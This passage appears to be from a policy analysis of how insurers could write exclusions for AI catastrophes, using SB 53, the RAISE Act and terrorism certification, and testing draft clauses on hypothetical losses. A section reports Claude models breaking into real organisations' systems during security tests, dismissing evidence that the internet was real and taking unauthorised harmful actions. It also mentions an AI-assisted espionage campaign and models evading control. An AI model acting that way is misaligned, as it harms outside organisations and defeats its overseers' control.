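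The shop cannot get some of the evidence. An attacker may have planted hidden instructions on another company's web page and since deleted them. The model company may hold version records and usage data, which Trout and colleagues hope it will agree to share with insurers. Investigators could also try to examine the model's internal workings, but researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are, and the company would have to expose trade secrets.

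Cost is a further obstacle. Few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation, as acknowledged in the proposal. No insurer would spend $80,000 on engineers to contest a $40,000 claim. In practice the exclusion might therefore affect mainly large claims, even though a faulty model could cause a catastrophe made up entirely of small ones. Insurers could share one investigation of the model, but each business would have set up its agent differently.

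### The ordinary hallucination

Language models sometimes hallucinate even when nothing unusual has happened. Suppose the shoe shop's agent handles 10,000 returns in a normal month and wrongly approves one in a thousand because the model invents a rule. The shop loses $1,000. Other shops lose similar amounts at different times, so an insurer can set a premium for these losses.

Now suppose an update raises the error rate to fifty in every thousand. The shop loses $50,000, and every other shop using the model also loses about fifty times its usual amount in the same month. An exclusion for model hallucinations would remove coverage for the $50,000 loss, but also for the $1,000 loss.

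Trout and colleagues do not want that result. They count hallucinated outputs and improper refunds among the everyday losses that a healthy AI insurance market should cover. Leung and colleagues found eight insurance products already advertised as covering hallucination.

Elsewhere, the proposal describes insurers as excluding "at-scale" outages of model companies. The same qualification could apply to hallucinations, and the $1,000 loss would then stay covered. But the policy would have to specify how many businesses a failure must affect to be "at-scale", and someone would have to count them, as under Houston Casualty's exclusion for widespread hacking.

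An insurer could instead cap what it pays for each event, but it would have to define what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that an AI policy should state, for example, whether similar hallucinations traced to one bad dataset count as a single loss.

### Losses without a faulty model

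AI agents can also cause losses together even when none of them has failed. Suppose 300 restaurants let AI agents buy their fish, and the wholesalers let AI agents set prices. A few restaurants order extra before a holiday, so the wholesalers' agents raise their prices. The other restaurants' agents take the higher prices as a sign of shortage and order early, which raises prices again. By evening the restaurants have bought four times as much fish as they can sell.

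Each agent made a defensible decision, and the agents run on models from three different companies. The insurer would receive 300 claims, and the exclusion would probably not apply to them, because no investigator could identify a model that failed.

Trout and colleagues compare such feedback loops to bank runs and to stock market crashes caused by trading programs. In one experiment they cite, two agents each correctly recognised a scam, but then reassured each other instead of checking independently. No failure among multiple agents has yet caused a catastrophic loss, and Trout and colleagues expect that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time. They treat the right policy wording as an open question.

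An exclusion for losses from "interactions between AI agents" would also exclude losses from an ordinary mistaken order whenever the buyer and seller both used agents. To show how the orders and prices had influenced each other, the insurer would need records from hundreds of businesses, most of them not its customers.

### Four incidents with unusually good records

Anthropic's investigation of its own models shows how hard attribution can be even when records exist. On July 30, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its explanation.

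An outside partner had built all the tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to enter. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

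The models' conduct also contributed. They tended to disregard or misread evidence that they had reached real systems, and they would take harmful actions to finish their tasks. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on that reasoning.

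Suppose one of the affected organisations had sued the partner that built the tests, and the partner's liability policy excluded failures of the underlying model. In July the partner could have argued that the misconfiguration caused the harm, so the exclusion did not apply. In September, although the events and the policy had not changed, its insurer could have replied that a sound model would have stopped.

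Anthropic's investigators reran the models from chosen points in the incidents with altered evidence, as an adjuster might do with the shoe shop's agent. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that it had no permission, which suggests that better instructions would have helped. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A third model had stopped by itself in the real incident after identifying its mistake, but it continued in most reruns.

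A separate incident weakens the case for blaming the misconfiguration alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic had full transcripts, the models themselves and their training data, but found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has engaged the evaluator METR to investigate independently. An insurer handling an ordinary claim would have far less evidence and time.

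### Excluding the catastrophe in order to insure it

Four of the proposal's 37 authors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents. Others work for insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and only Trout is presumed to endorse every claim. AIUC ties its insurance to an audit against a standard called AIUC-1, according to Leung and colleagues, so the company could benefit if insurers adopted the audits and logging rules that the proposal recommends. This is a reason to treat those recommendations with caution, but the shoe shop's insurer would need the records no matter who sold the audit.

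Trout and colleagues see exclusion as a first step. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They want policies to isolate the catastrophic risks so that insurers can price them separately and perhaps place them in a dedicated pool. AI developers might own a mutual insurer for this purpose, with governments paying for the largest losses.

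This would answer the complaint that an exclusion leaves victims unpaid, but insurers could still disagree about what caused a loss. The shoe shop's ordinary insurer might blame the model while the pool blamed the shop's instructions. The shop might then end up with no payment from either, as Iso-Tex did with its radioactive waste. To prevent this, the two insurers could agree in advance to pay the shop first and argue about the cause afterwards.

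### The four requirements, failure by failure

The proposal's three examples do so differently on the four requirements that an insurer might sensibly exclude one and keep the others covered.

| Requirement | Outage | Systemic defect | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes | Once somebody has identified it | The wrong answer is, but its cause often isn't |
| Provable at claim time | Usually, from public notices and service logs | Probably only with the model company's help | Rarely without saved records |
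| Leaves ordinary losses covered | No, because it removes routine outages too | Yes, if the policy defines "systemic" well | No |
| Acceptable to courts and regulators | Probably, since similar supplier exclusions exist | Depends on the definition | Doubtful for businesses that sell AI services |

For a company that sells AI agents, excluding hallucinations would raise the same complaint of illusory cover as Berkley's exclusion does. An outage exclusion would be easier to defend, but it would remove cover that cyber policies often provide today.

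An exclusion limited to systemic defects comes closest to what insurers want. It would work best if the model company announced the defect, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty update. But the company would have good reason to describe the problem as something else, because announcing a defect could leave thousands of its customers without coverage and encourage them to sue the company instead.

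## Statutory definitions of AI catastrophe and official certification

Insurers that cannot rely on model companies to announce their own defects could rely on a government's definition or certification instead. California and New York have laws that define AI catastrophe, and an insurer could copy one of those definitions into a policy. The US Treasury Secretary can certify that an attack was terrorism, and that decision changes what many policies pay. An official could similarly certify that an event was an AI catastrophe.

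### What California calls a catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It makes the developers of the most advanced models publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines that risk in one long sentence with five elements:

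- The risk must be "foreseeable and material".
- Something the developer does with a frontier model, such as building, storing, using or deploying it, must "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm must amount to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to property losses above $1 billion.
- All of that harm must come from one incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model must do one of three listed things.

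To meet the definition, the model must give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The crimes covered are acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them.

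Anyone drafting an exclusion based on SB 53 should work from the statute itself. Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law, *California's SB 53*, presents the harm and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives, but under the statute the conduct counts only if the harm is also large enough. An exclusion that followed the guide would apply to an AI agent that extorted $900 from one shop.

The legislature changed the threshold for that harm while drafting the law. A California Assembly committee analysed a 2025 draft that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final version defines property as tangible or intangible and excludes falls in share value, but it does not mention lost income. If an AI agent stopped card payments for a week, shops could lose billions of dollars in sales without damage to anything they own. To exclude those losses, the insurer would have to argue that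 a lost sale is a loss of intangible property.

The list of conduct keeps most ordinary failures out of the definition. If an AI coding agent wrote a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, the damage might pass $1 billion, but the agent would not have attacked anyone, committed a crime or escaped control. An AI signalling system that mistakenly sent two trains down the same track and killed 60 people would also fall outside the definition. Businesses would want to keep cover for both losses, but an insurer worried about accumulation would be more reluctant to cover the faulty update.

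The definition covers some losses that a cyber war exclusion misses, because it doesn't require a state to be involved. If a company's test agent broke into a payment network and shut it down, that might well count as a cyberattack without oversight. But the statute doesn't define "cyberattack", and murder, extortion and theft all depend on the offender's state of mind, so an insurer relying on those crimes would have to prove something like intent in a machine.

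Human supervision could also keep an attack outside the definition. In November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed attackers using Claude for espionage against dozens of targets. According to Trout and colleagues, the model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations without human intervention. People handled the rest, and a court could reasonably call that meaningful oversight. If a similar campaign destroyed $2 billion of data, the definition might therefore not apply.

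### Material contribution

SB 53 does not define how large a contribution must be to count as material. In ordinary legal use, "material" means more than trivial, so the causal standard is probably narrower than "arising out of" and broader than California's predominant cause test.

The shoe shop's refunds are far too small to be a catastrophe, but they show how the two tests differ. The shop should win under the test that Trout and colleagues propose, because its careless instruction was the more likely cause of any particular refund. Under a test of material contribution, the insurer would have a good case, because the model made every refund decision and a better model might have refused.

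The statute's main sentence concerns the developer's activity, and "deployment" includes making the model available to others. Releasing a model contributes to nearly everything it later does, so this part of the test is easy to meet. A better test for a policy would be whether the model itself contributed to the loss.

One of the statute's exceptions removes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The others are for lawful activity of the federal government and for information already available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. In the statute, the exception for combined software mainly repeats the requirement of material contribution, but it could reverse the burden of proof if a drafter copied it into a policy as a write-back. A Californian business would then probably have to show that the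 model's part was minor, using records that the model company holds. If the drafter put the same words in the trigger instead, the insurer would have to prove that the model's part was material.

### A threshold of 10^26 operations

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A data centre with 100,000 chips running at full speed, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold in a little under twelve days.

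An adjuster usually has no way to check how much computation was used to train a model. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report with the release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other things, but the report does not have to include the training computation. The report's existence is still useful evidence, because a developer that publishes one has treated the model as a frontier model. But a vendor may have built its product on an open model from a foreign company that publishes no such report.

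The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. As computing gets cheaper, models that do routine office work will pass 10^26 operations, and the exclusion will apply to more products without anyone rewriting it. Meanwhile, smaller models will become able to do things that once required a frontier model. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

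Every year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model meets the definition. The legislature would then have to act to change it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by rule, which would have been faster.

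A policy could use the definition "as amended", as nuclear exclusions do with the Atomic Energy Act. But if legislators amended the definition to change which companies must file safety reports, they might unintentionally change the insurance coverage of other businesses, such as bakeries. A policy could instead use the definition in SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which refers to any foundation model from a frontier developer. This avoids counting the computing operations used to train the particular model, but someone still has to establish that the developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

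### New York's version

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as California does, with the same thresholds, conduct and exceptions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

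The original New York bill was narrower. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is harder to prove than a material contribution. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a model also had to have cost more than $100 million in computation and used more than 10^26 operations. An insurer can now use one definition in both states, though the two laws handle incident reports differently.

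| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

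These reports would be valuable evidence for an insurer, but both states exempt them from public records laws, and the annual summaries will be anonymous. A report is also not an admission of fault, and the RAISE Act expressly lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

New York's arrangement may eventually be more useful because the Department of Financial Services also regulates insurance. The department's new AI office can make rules requiring further reporting or publication. For example, it could require a developer to announce that an incident had met the statutory thresholds without releasing the technical details. Neither law requires such an announcement now.

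### From a risk to an event

Both laws define a danger that a developer has to manage, but an exclusion has to describe something that has already happened. Their closest term is "critical safety incident", which includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". An insurer could use that phrase, but it would have to prove that the risk had been foreseeable and material beforehand. A catastrophe that nobody foresaw might therefore stay covered, even though the insurer wants to exclude it. The drafter should drop the foreseeability requirement and describe only the harm and the conduct that led to it.

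The whole term "critical safety incident" would be much too broad, because it also includes a loss of control that injures one person and some cases in which a model deceives its developer but has not yet hurt anyone.

The thresholds need more work, because they measure total harm and an adjuster has only one claim. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks 100,000 businesses and destroys an average of $9,900 worth of data at each. The total is $990 million, so a bakery that lost $40,000 is covered. If the average were $10,100, the total would be $1.01 billion and the bakery would get nothing for the same loss.

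A policy can state that the threshold applies to the combined losses of all victims. The insurer must still prove the total, even though businesses may value the same lost data differently and some will never report a loss. The drafter must also decide which losses belong to a "single incident", a term that neither statute defines. If one model tricks 5,000 companies into sending it money over six weeks, either each theft or the whole campaign could count as a single incident.

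The officials who receive the reports do not have to rule on these questions. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews what developers send it, but SB 53 does not require it to declare that a catastrophe has occurred.

### How terrorism certification works

American insurers faced about $43 billion in insured losses, in 2013 dollars, from the attacks of September 11, 2001. They then excluded terrorism wherever state law allowed. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in many types of commercial policy and commits the government to sharing the largest losses.

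An attack counts only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The current law, in U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, requires the Secretary to find that the act:

- was an act of terrorism
- was violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure
- caused damage in the United States, or to certain American aircraft, ships or diplomatic premises
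- was the work of one or more individuals trying to coerce the American population or to influence the government by coercion

The Secretary cannot certify an act if property and casualty insurance losses from it total $5 million or less. The Secretary also cannot certify acts in a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation. The Secretary must make the decision personally, and nobody can challenge it in court.

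The federal government pays only if the industry's insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of policy, and the government then pays 80% of its remaining losses. An insurer with $500 million of such premiums and $300 million of losses would have a deductible of $100 million. The government would pay $160 million of the remaining $200 million, and the insurer would bear $140 million in total. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay for combined losses above $100 billion in a year.

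Certification can also trigger an exclusion. Businesses can decline terrorism cover, and many policies then exclude loss from a certified act. The U.S. Treasury's *The Process for Certifying an "Act of Terrorism"* (2015) notes that the Insurance Services Office drafted one such exclusion and that some state regulators approved it. An AI exclusion that depended on official certification would therefore have a direct precedent.

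### Why the Boston bombing was not certified

Treasury had never certified an act of terrorism when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the programme in 2020, and it does not appear to have done so since. The best-known candidate for certification is the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured hundreds.

The insured losses were too small. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* reports that Massachusetts officials put them at $2.1 million in the types of insurance that count, below the $5 million minimum. Health and life insurance do not count, so an attack can injure many people without reaching the minimum. Three Mile Island cost a lot of money but failed the test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence because it released little radiation.

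Treasury reviewed the Boston Marathon bombing internally but told nobody. Seventeen months after the attack, a spokesperson said only that the Secretary had "not determined" that it was an act of terrorism, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023). Some insurers could not tell whether the size of the losses or doubt about the bombers' motives was preventing certification. Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014) reported that Massachusetts's 25 largest insurers and its insurer of last resort had received 207 property and casualty claims.

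Certification would have hurt businesses that had declined terrorism cover. Eamon Kelly, a Chicago lawyer quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing*, called the lack of certification "a win for policyholders, particularly small businesses". A Treasury Secretary's certificate can open federal funds to one business and end another's cover.

### Waiting for the Secretary

The Act sets no deadline for a decision. When Treasury asked for comments in 2015, seven of the nine replies favoured a time limit, with suggestions ranging from under 30 days to 90 days. Treasury refused to adopt one because investigators might still be looking for the attackers and losses can take a long time to add up. The Insurance Services Office had advised that estimating workers' compensation losses with fairly high confidence would take at least six months.

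Treasury also pointed out that its decision is final, so it could not correct a mistake made in a hurry. This finality spares insurers years of litigation, but it also makes the official slower to decide.

Insurers are expected to decide claims sooner than that. A model regulation that most states have adopted in some form gives them 21 days after receiving proper proof of loss, although they can ask for more time to investigate. Four of the five insurers that GAO interviewed said they could be unsure whether to pay if Treasury said nothing.

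Under rules from December 2016, the US Treasury must publish a notice within 30 days of starting a formal review and announce a decision within five business days of making it, but no rule requires it to start a review. Britain's stricter system gives its Treasury 21 days to certify an attack once Pool Re, the mutual company that reinsures terrorism losses, asks for a formal review. The limit used to be ten days, but the police needed longer to establish whether an event was terrorism.

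### When the programme expires

The American programme ends on December 31, 2027. The House of Representatives voted in June 2026 to continue it (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The House bill would also tighten the deadlines for certification (Recamara, 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension on September 28, but at the end of that month the two versions still differed on important thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

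If the programme lapsed, nobody could certify an attack, and an exclusion for certified acts could not be triggered. Insurers prepare for this by filing conditional exclusions, often more than a year ahead, that take effect only if the law expires. The exclusions GAO reviewed suggested that insurers would cap cover at $25 million for an attack and exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons entirely. An AI exclusion tied to a temporary federal scheme would need a similar fallback that defines the catastrophe without relying on official certification.

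### A certificate for AI

As it stands, the terrorism programme would apply to few AI catastrophes. An attack by people using an AI system could qualify, but a disaster that an AI system caused by itself would not, because the Act requires individuals to have committed the attack. Accidents would not qualify either, because the Act requires an effort to coerce. The programme also excludes professional liability insurance, which would pay for much of the harm from bad AI advice.

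Ordinary cyberattacks already fit the statutory definition of terrorism badly. GAO's Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, explains that a data breach may be neither violent nor dangerous, that most ransomware gangs want money rather than political influence, and that the damaged server may be abroad.

Congress could create a separate certificate for AI. Suppose an official certified that a named model had attacked hospitals between March 3 and March 6 and had caused more than $1 billion in damage. An adjuster handling a bakery's claim would then not have to investigate the model or add up other people's losses. The adjuster would only have to determine whether the bakery's own loss came from the certified attack, and could often do so from dates and network records. Every insurer would also start from the same finding. Without one, courts in New Jersey and California could reach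 different conclusions about the same event.

The official would need help from people who can test models, read logs and require companies to hand over records. The government has some of this expertise at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of a federal standards agency, which works on testing advanced models. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary results from classified tests with insurers. But testing a model before release is different from establishing what it did during a disaster. Even with full transcripts, Anthropic found no single root cause for one of its models' misconduct.

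Cooperation between agencies is also harder than it looks. Treasury expected the Department of Homeland Security to help it assess possible terrorist acts, but GAO found that the relevant office in the department thought it only had to report on certain anti-terrorism technologies. An AI incident could involve several more agencies.

Certifying an AI catastrophe would probably attract more political pressure than certifying an act of terrorism. Few politicians mind calling a bombing terrorism, but an AI certificate would name a company, perhaps one that supplies the government or employs thousands of voters. It could also cancel cover for businesses that had done nothing wrong. An official might delay for either reason, and if the statute barred judicial review, nobody could challenge the delay in court.

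### Backstops without an event

A certificate would be easier to defend if it also triggered payments to the people whose cover it removed. Trout and colleagues want a government backstop for AI catastrophes modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, with private insurers and AI developers bearing the first layers of loss. They prefer this model to the terrorism programme, which they call a straight subsidy that may have encouraged carelessness. In exchange for the backstop, the government could demand security measures, openness and contributions to the cost.

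The proposal mentions weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI as risks that would need such arrangements. Its account of the backstop does not define the event that would release public money, and no government AI backstop proposed in 2025 or 2026 appears to define one. Dollar amounts could separate one layer from the next, but someone would still have to decide which losses count towards them.

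The federal government has not solved this for cyberattacks either. Naamane advises that any federal cyber scheme start with criteria for the type and size of attack it would cover. In 2022, GAO recommended that two agencies assess whether such a scheme was needed. In April 2025, Treasury still could not say when that work would be finished.

If Congress creates an AI backstop, the exclusion in ordinary policies should use the same certificate as the backstop. The decision that removed a loss from the bakery's policy would then bring it into the public scheme, so the loss could not be excluded from both.

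### Statutes, certificates and the four requirements

A certificate is about as observable as a trigger can be, because anyone can read it. The elements of SB 53 vary widely in how observable they are. People can count deaths, but they cannot see how many operations went into training a model, and two experts could easily disagree about whether a model evaded control.

The main weakness of both approaches is the difficulty of proving, when a claim is made, that the exclusion applies. An insurer that copied the statutory definition would need confidential incident reports and a total of everyone's losses. With certification, it would need only the official's decision, but the official might take a year or never announce one. A policy could require the insurer to pay claims in the meantime and let it recover the money if the event was later certified, though a small business that had already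 spent the money on repairs might be unable to return it.

Statutory definitions and official certification can both leave ordinary losses covered. Because SB 53 combines high thresholds with listed conduct, its definition preserves cover for mispriced orders, wrong refunds and faulty updates better than any AI exclusion now on the market. It also leaves insurers covering some very large accidents. The breadth of a certificate would depend on the criteria Congress chose. A $5 million minimum like the terrorism programme's would be far too low to identify a catastrophe.

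Courts and regulators would probably accept policy wording taken from a statute, provided the drafter had reworded it to describe an event rather than a risk. They already accept terrorism exclusions that depend on official certification. An insurer can use SB 53's definition in a policy now, but it cannot appoint an official to certify an AI catastrophe.

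## Four draft AI exclusions tested on seven losses

None of the AI exclusions in use or under discussion meets all four requirements, although some of the older exclusions come close.

| Exclusion | Observable | Provable at claim time | Leaves ordinary losses covered | Acceptable to courts and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive contamination | Yes, with a meter | Usually | Yes, for most businesses | Yes |
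| State cyberattack that seriously harms a country (LMA 5567A) | The harm is, but the state's role often isn't | Rarely | Yes | Lloyd's accepts it, courts haven't ruled |
| Virus (CP 01 40) | Yes, in a laboratory | Usually, in a pandemic | Not for food businesses | Yes |
| Computer error or attack (LMA 5401) | Mostly | Often | No | Less certain as more equipment contains computers |
| Hacking that hits 150 other customers (Houston Casualty) | Only to the insurer | After up to 90 days | Mostly | Unknown |
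| Generative AI (CG 40 47) | If the AI is visible | Depends on records | No | Regulators rarely object, courts haven't ruled |
| Any AI (PC 51380) | Partly | Depends on records | No | Doubtful for businesses that use AI throughout |
| Failure of the underlying model (proposed) | Outages are, other failures often aren't | Rarely without logs | Only if limited to systemic defects | Depends on the wording |
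| SB 53's definition of catastrophe | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Probably, once reworded |
| Official certificate | Yes | Only after the official decides | Depends on the criteria | Probably |

The nuclear and virus exclusions work for similar reasons. An adjuster can find radioactive material or a virus without deciding who was to blame. Neither exclusion depends on the size of the loss, so nobody has to add up other people's claims. Both exclude small losses along with large ones, but most businesses rarely suffer the small ones.

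An AI exclusion can't easily copy this, because small AI losses are becoming part of ordinary business and a clause that ignores size will exclude too many of them. To keep them covered, the drafter has to make the exclusion depend on the amount of harm, the AI system's conduct or an official decision, each of which is harder to establish than the presence of a virus.

### The draft clauses

The clauses below are original illustrations, and no insurer uses them.

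| Clause | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Technology | We will not pay for loss arising out of the output or operation of artificial intelligence, meaning any system that is trained on data and produces content, predictions, decisions or actions. |
| Model failure | We will not pay for loss caused by an outage of, or a defect in, a foundation model that another company supplies to you or your vendors. |
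| Conduct and harm | We will not pay for loss from an incident in which an AI system gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. This applies only if the incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs all its victims together more than $1 billion. |
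| Certificate | We will not pay for loss caused by an event that the Secretary of the Treasury has certified as an AI catastrophe. |

The conduct clause is adapted from SB 53, but it describes an event instead of a risk and counts lost income as well as damaged property. The certificate clause follows ISO's *Exclusion of Certified Acts of Terrorism* (2002). No law yet lets the Secretary certify an AI catastrophe. For the test, we assume that Congress has let the Secretary certify any event to which an AI system materially contributed and which passes the conduct clause's harm thresholds.

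### The losses

1. A security company sends out a faulty update that its engineers wrote. Computers crash at thousands of businesses, which lose $5 billion altogether.
2. The same update causes the same crashes, but an AI coding agent drafted it and an engineer approved it.
3. A defect in one foundation model makes AI agents at 40,000 firms pay invoices twice. Each firm loses $50,000, for a total of $2 billion.
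4. During a security test, a model breaks into one outside company and destroys records worth $3 million.
5. A criminal gang directs AI agents that shut down computers at 2,000 hospitals. Three hundred patients die, and the losses reach $60 billion.
6. A terrorist group makes a pathogen with expert help from an AI model. It kills 20,000 people and closes businesses across a continent.
7. An AI system that controls a national power grid misjudges demand. The grid stays down for nine days, at a cost of $80 billion.

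A good exclusion would leave both faulty updates and the break-in covered. It would remove the hospital attack, the pathogen and the blackout.

The double payments are harder to classify. Trout and colleagues think that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, so the industry could bear $2 billion. But an insurer that covered a quarter of the firms would owe $500 million from a single cause. The table lists the double payments as a loss to exclude because insurers are trying to avoid this kind of accumulation.

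| Loss | Desired result | Technology | Model failure | Conduct and harm | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update, no AI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Faulty update drafted by AI | Covered | Excluded (wrong) | Disputed | Covered | Excluded if certified (wrong) |
| Double payments at 40,000 firms | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered (wrong) | Excluded if certified |
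| Break-in at one company | Covered | Excluded (wrong) | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| Hospital attack | Excluded | Excluded | Covered (wrong) | Disputed | Excluded if certified |
| Pathogen | Excluded | Excluded | Covered (wrong) | Excluded | Excluded if certified |
| Grid failure | Excluded | Excluded | Probably covered (wrong) | Covered (wrong) | Excluded if certified |

These results assume that the insurer can prove the facts, which is optimistic. To exclude the pathogen loss under the technology clause, for example, a restaurant's insurer would need evidence of what a terrorist group had typed into a chatbot.

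### Ordinary losses that the clauses exclude

The technology clause excludes an airline's claim if a coding agent drafted the faulty update, but not if a person did. An engineer's approval of the agent's update makes no difference because the loss still arose out of the agent's output.

The break-in caused a $3 million loss at one company. If a human tester had entered the wrong network by mistake and deleted the same records, the tester's liability insurer would ordinarily have paid.

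Under the model-failure clause, coverage for both losses depends on what counts as a "defect". The insurer would argue that a sound model would not have written the bad line of code or entered the wrong network. The policyholder would reply that every coding tool makes mistakes, and that the engineer or the people who set up the test should have prevented the harm. Anthropic's investigation of its own models' break-ins gave some support to both kinds of argument.

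The certificate clause could exclude the faulty AI-drafted update, which should stay covered. The update cost $5 billion, above the clause's $1 billion threshold, and AI materially contributed to it, so the Secretary could certify it. Raising the threshold to $50 billion would keep the update covered and still exclude the hospital attack and the grid failure, but it would also leave the double payments covered, an accumulation that insurers want to exclude. No dollar threshold can give the desired result for both the update and the double payments, because the double payments cost only $2 billion, less than the update.

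### Catastrophes that stay covered

The model-failure clause does not exclude the hospital attack or the pathogen, because the models gave the gang and the terrorists what they asked for and so did not fail. It probably does not exclude the blackout either, because a controller trained only on grid data is not a foundation model.

The conduct clause does not exclude the blackout, for a different reason. The controller made a bad forecast, but it did not attack anyone or escape anyone's control. A drafter could add "causes the failure of an essential service" to the list, but insurers already have infrastructure exclusions that apply to a grid failure without requiring proof that AI caused it.

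SB 53's list also omits paying invoices twice. The list covers dangerous conduct, but losses can accumulate from ordinary mistakes that many businesses make at once.

The words "without meaningful human supervision" have an odd effect in the hospital attack. The hospitals keep their cover if the gang's members chose them as targets and watched the agents closely, but lose it if the gang let the agents run by themselves. Deleting those words would remove this oddity, but the clause would then apply to any sufficiently harmful cyberattack carried out by AI agents. If most attackers come to use agents, the clause would become a general exclusion for catastrophic cyberattacks, and the insurer might as well write one and avoid having to prove anything about AI.

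### A $50,000 claim and a $1 billion threshold

A clause that depends on total harm has a further problem, because neither the policyholder nor the insurer knows the total when the claim arrives. Suppose the conduct clause did list mistaken payments, so that cover for the 40,000 firms depended only on the $1 billion threshold. The firms might discover their losses at this rate:

| Days after the first claim | Firms that have found a loss | Total known loss |
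|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,000 | $150 million |
| 21 | 9,000 | $450 million |
| 60 | 20,000 | $1 billion |
| 120 | 40,000 | $2 billion |

In most American states, an insurer should normally answer within 21 days when the first firm sends proper proof of its loss. On day 21 the known total is less than half the threshold, so the insurer has no ground for refusing the claim. By day 61 it has one, but the exclusion also applies to the firms it has already paid. An insurer that covers 5% of the firms would also have seen only 450 claims by day 21, worth $22.5 million, and would have to guess at the rest.

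Once losses total $1 billion, another $50,000 loss at one more firm ends cover for all the firms. Insurers would therefore have a strong reason to look for more victims, while policyholders' lawyers would argue that some of the losses came from a different defect.

American insurers have used an exclusion of this kind before. In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) asked state regulators to approve a terrorism exclusion. The regulators rejected the first version as too broad, according to Thomas's *Exclusion of Terrorist-Related Harms From Insurance Coverage*. ISO then added thresholds, so that the exclusion would apply only if an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage or, for liability policies, seriously injured at least 50 people (ISO, 2001). PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Filings Now Cover $25 Million Terror Loss* (2002) reported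 that ISO meant the change to keep smaller attacks covered. The American Association of Insurance Services, another drafting body, adopted similar figures (Insurance Journal, 2002).

By February 2002, 45 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had approved ISO's exclusion. Regulators can evidently accept a threshold that policyholders cannot check, at least when the alternative is a complete exclusion.

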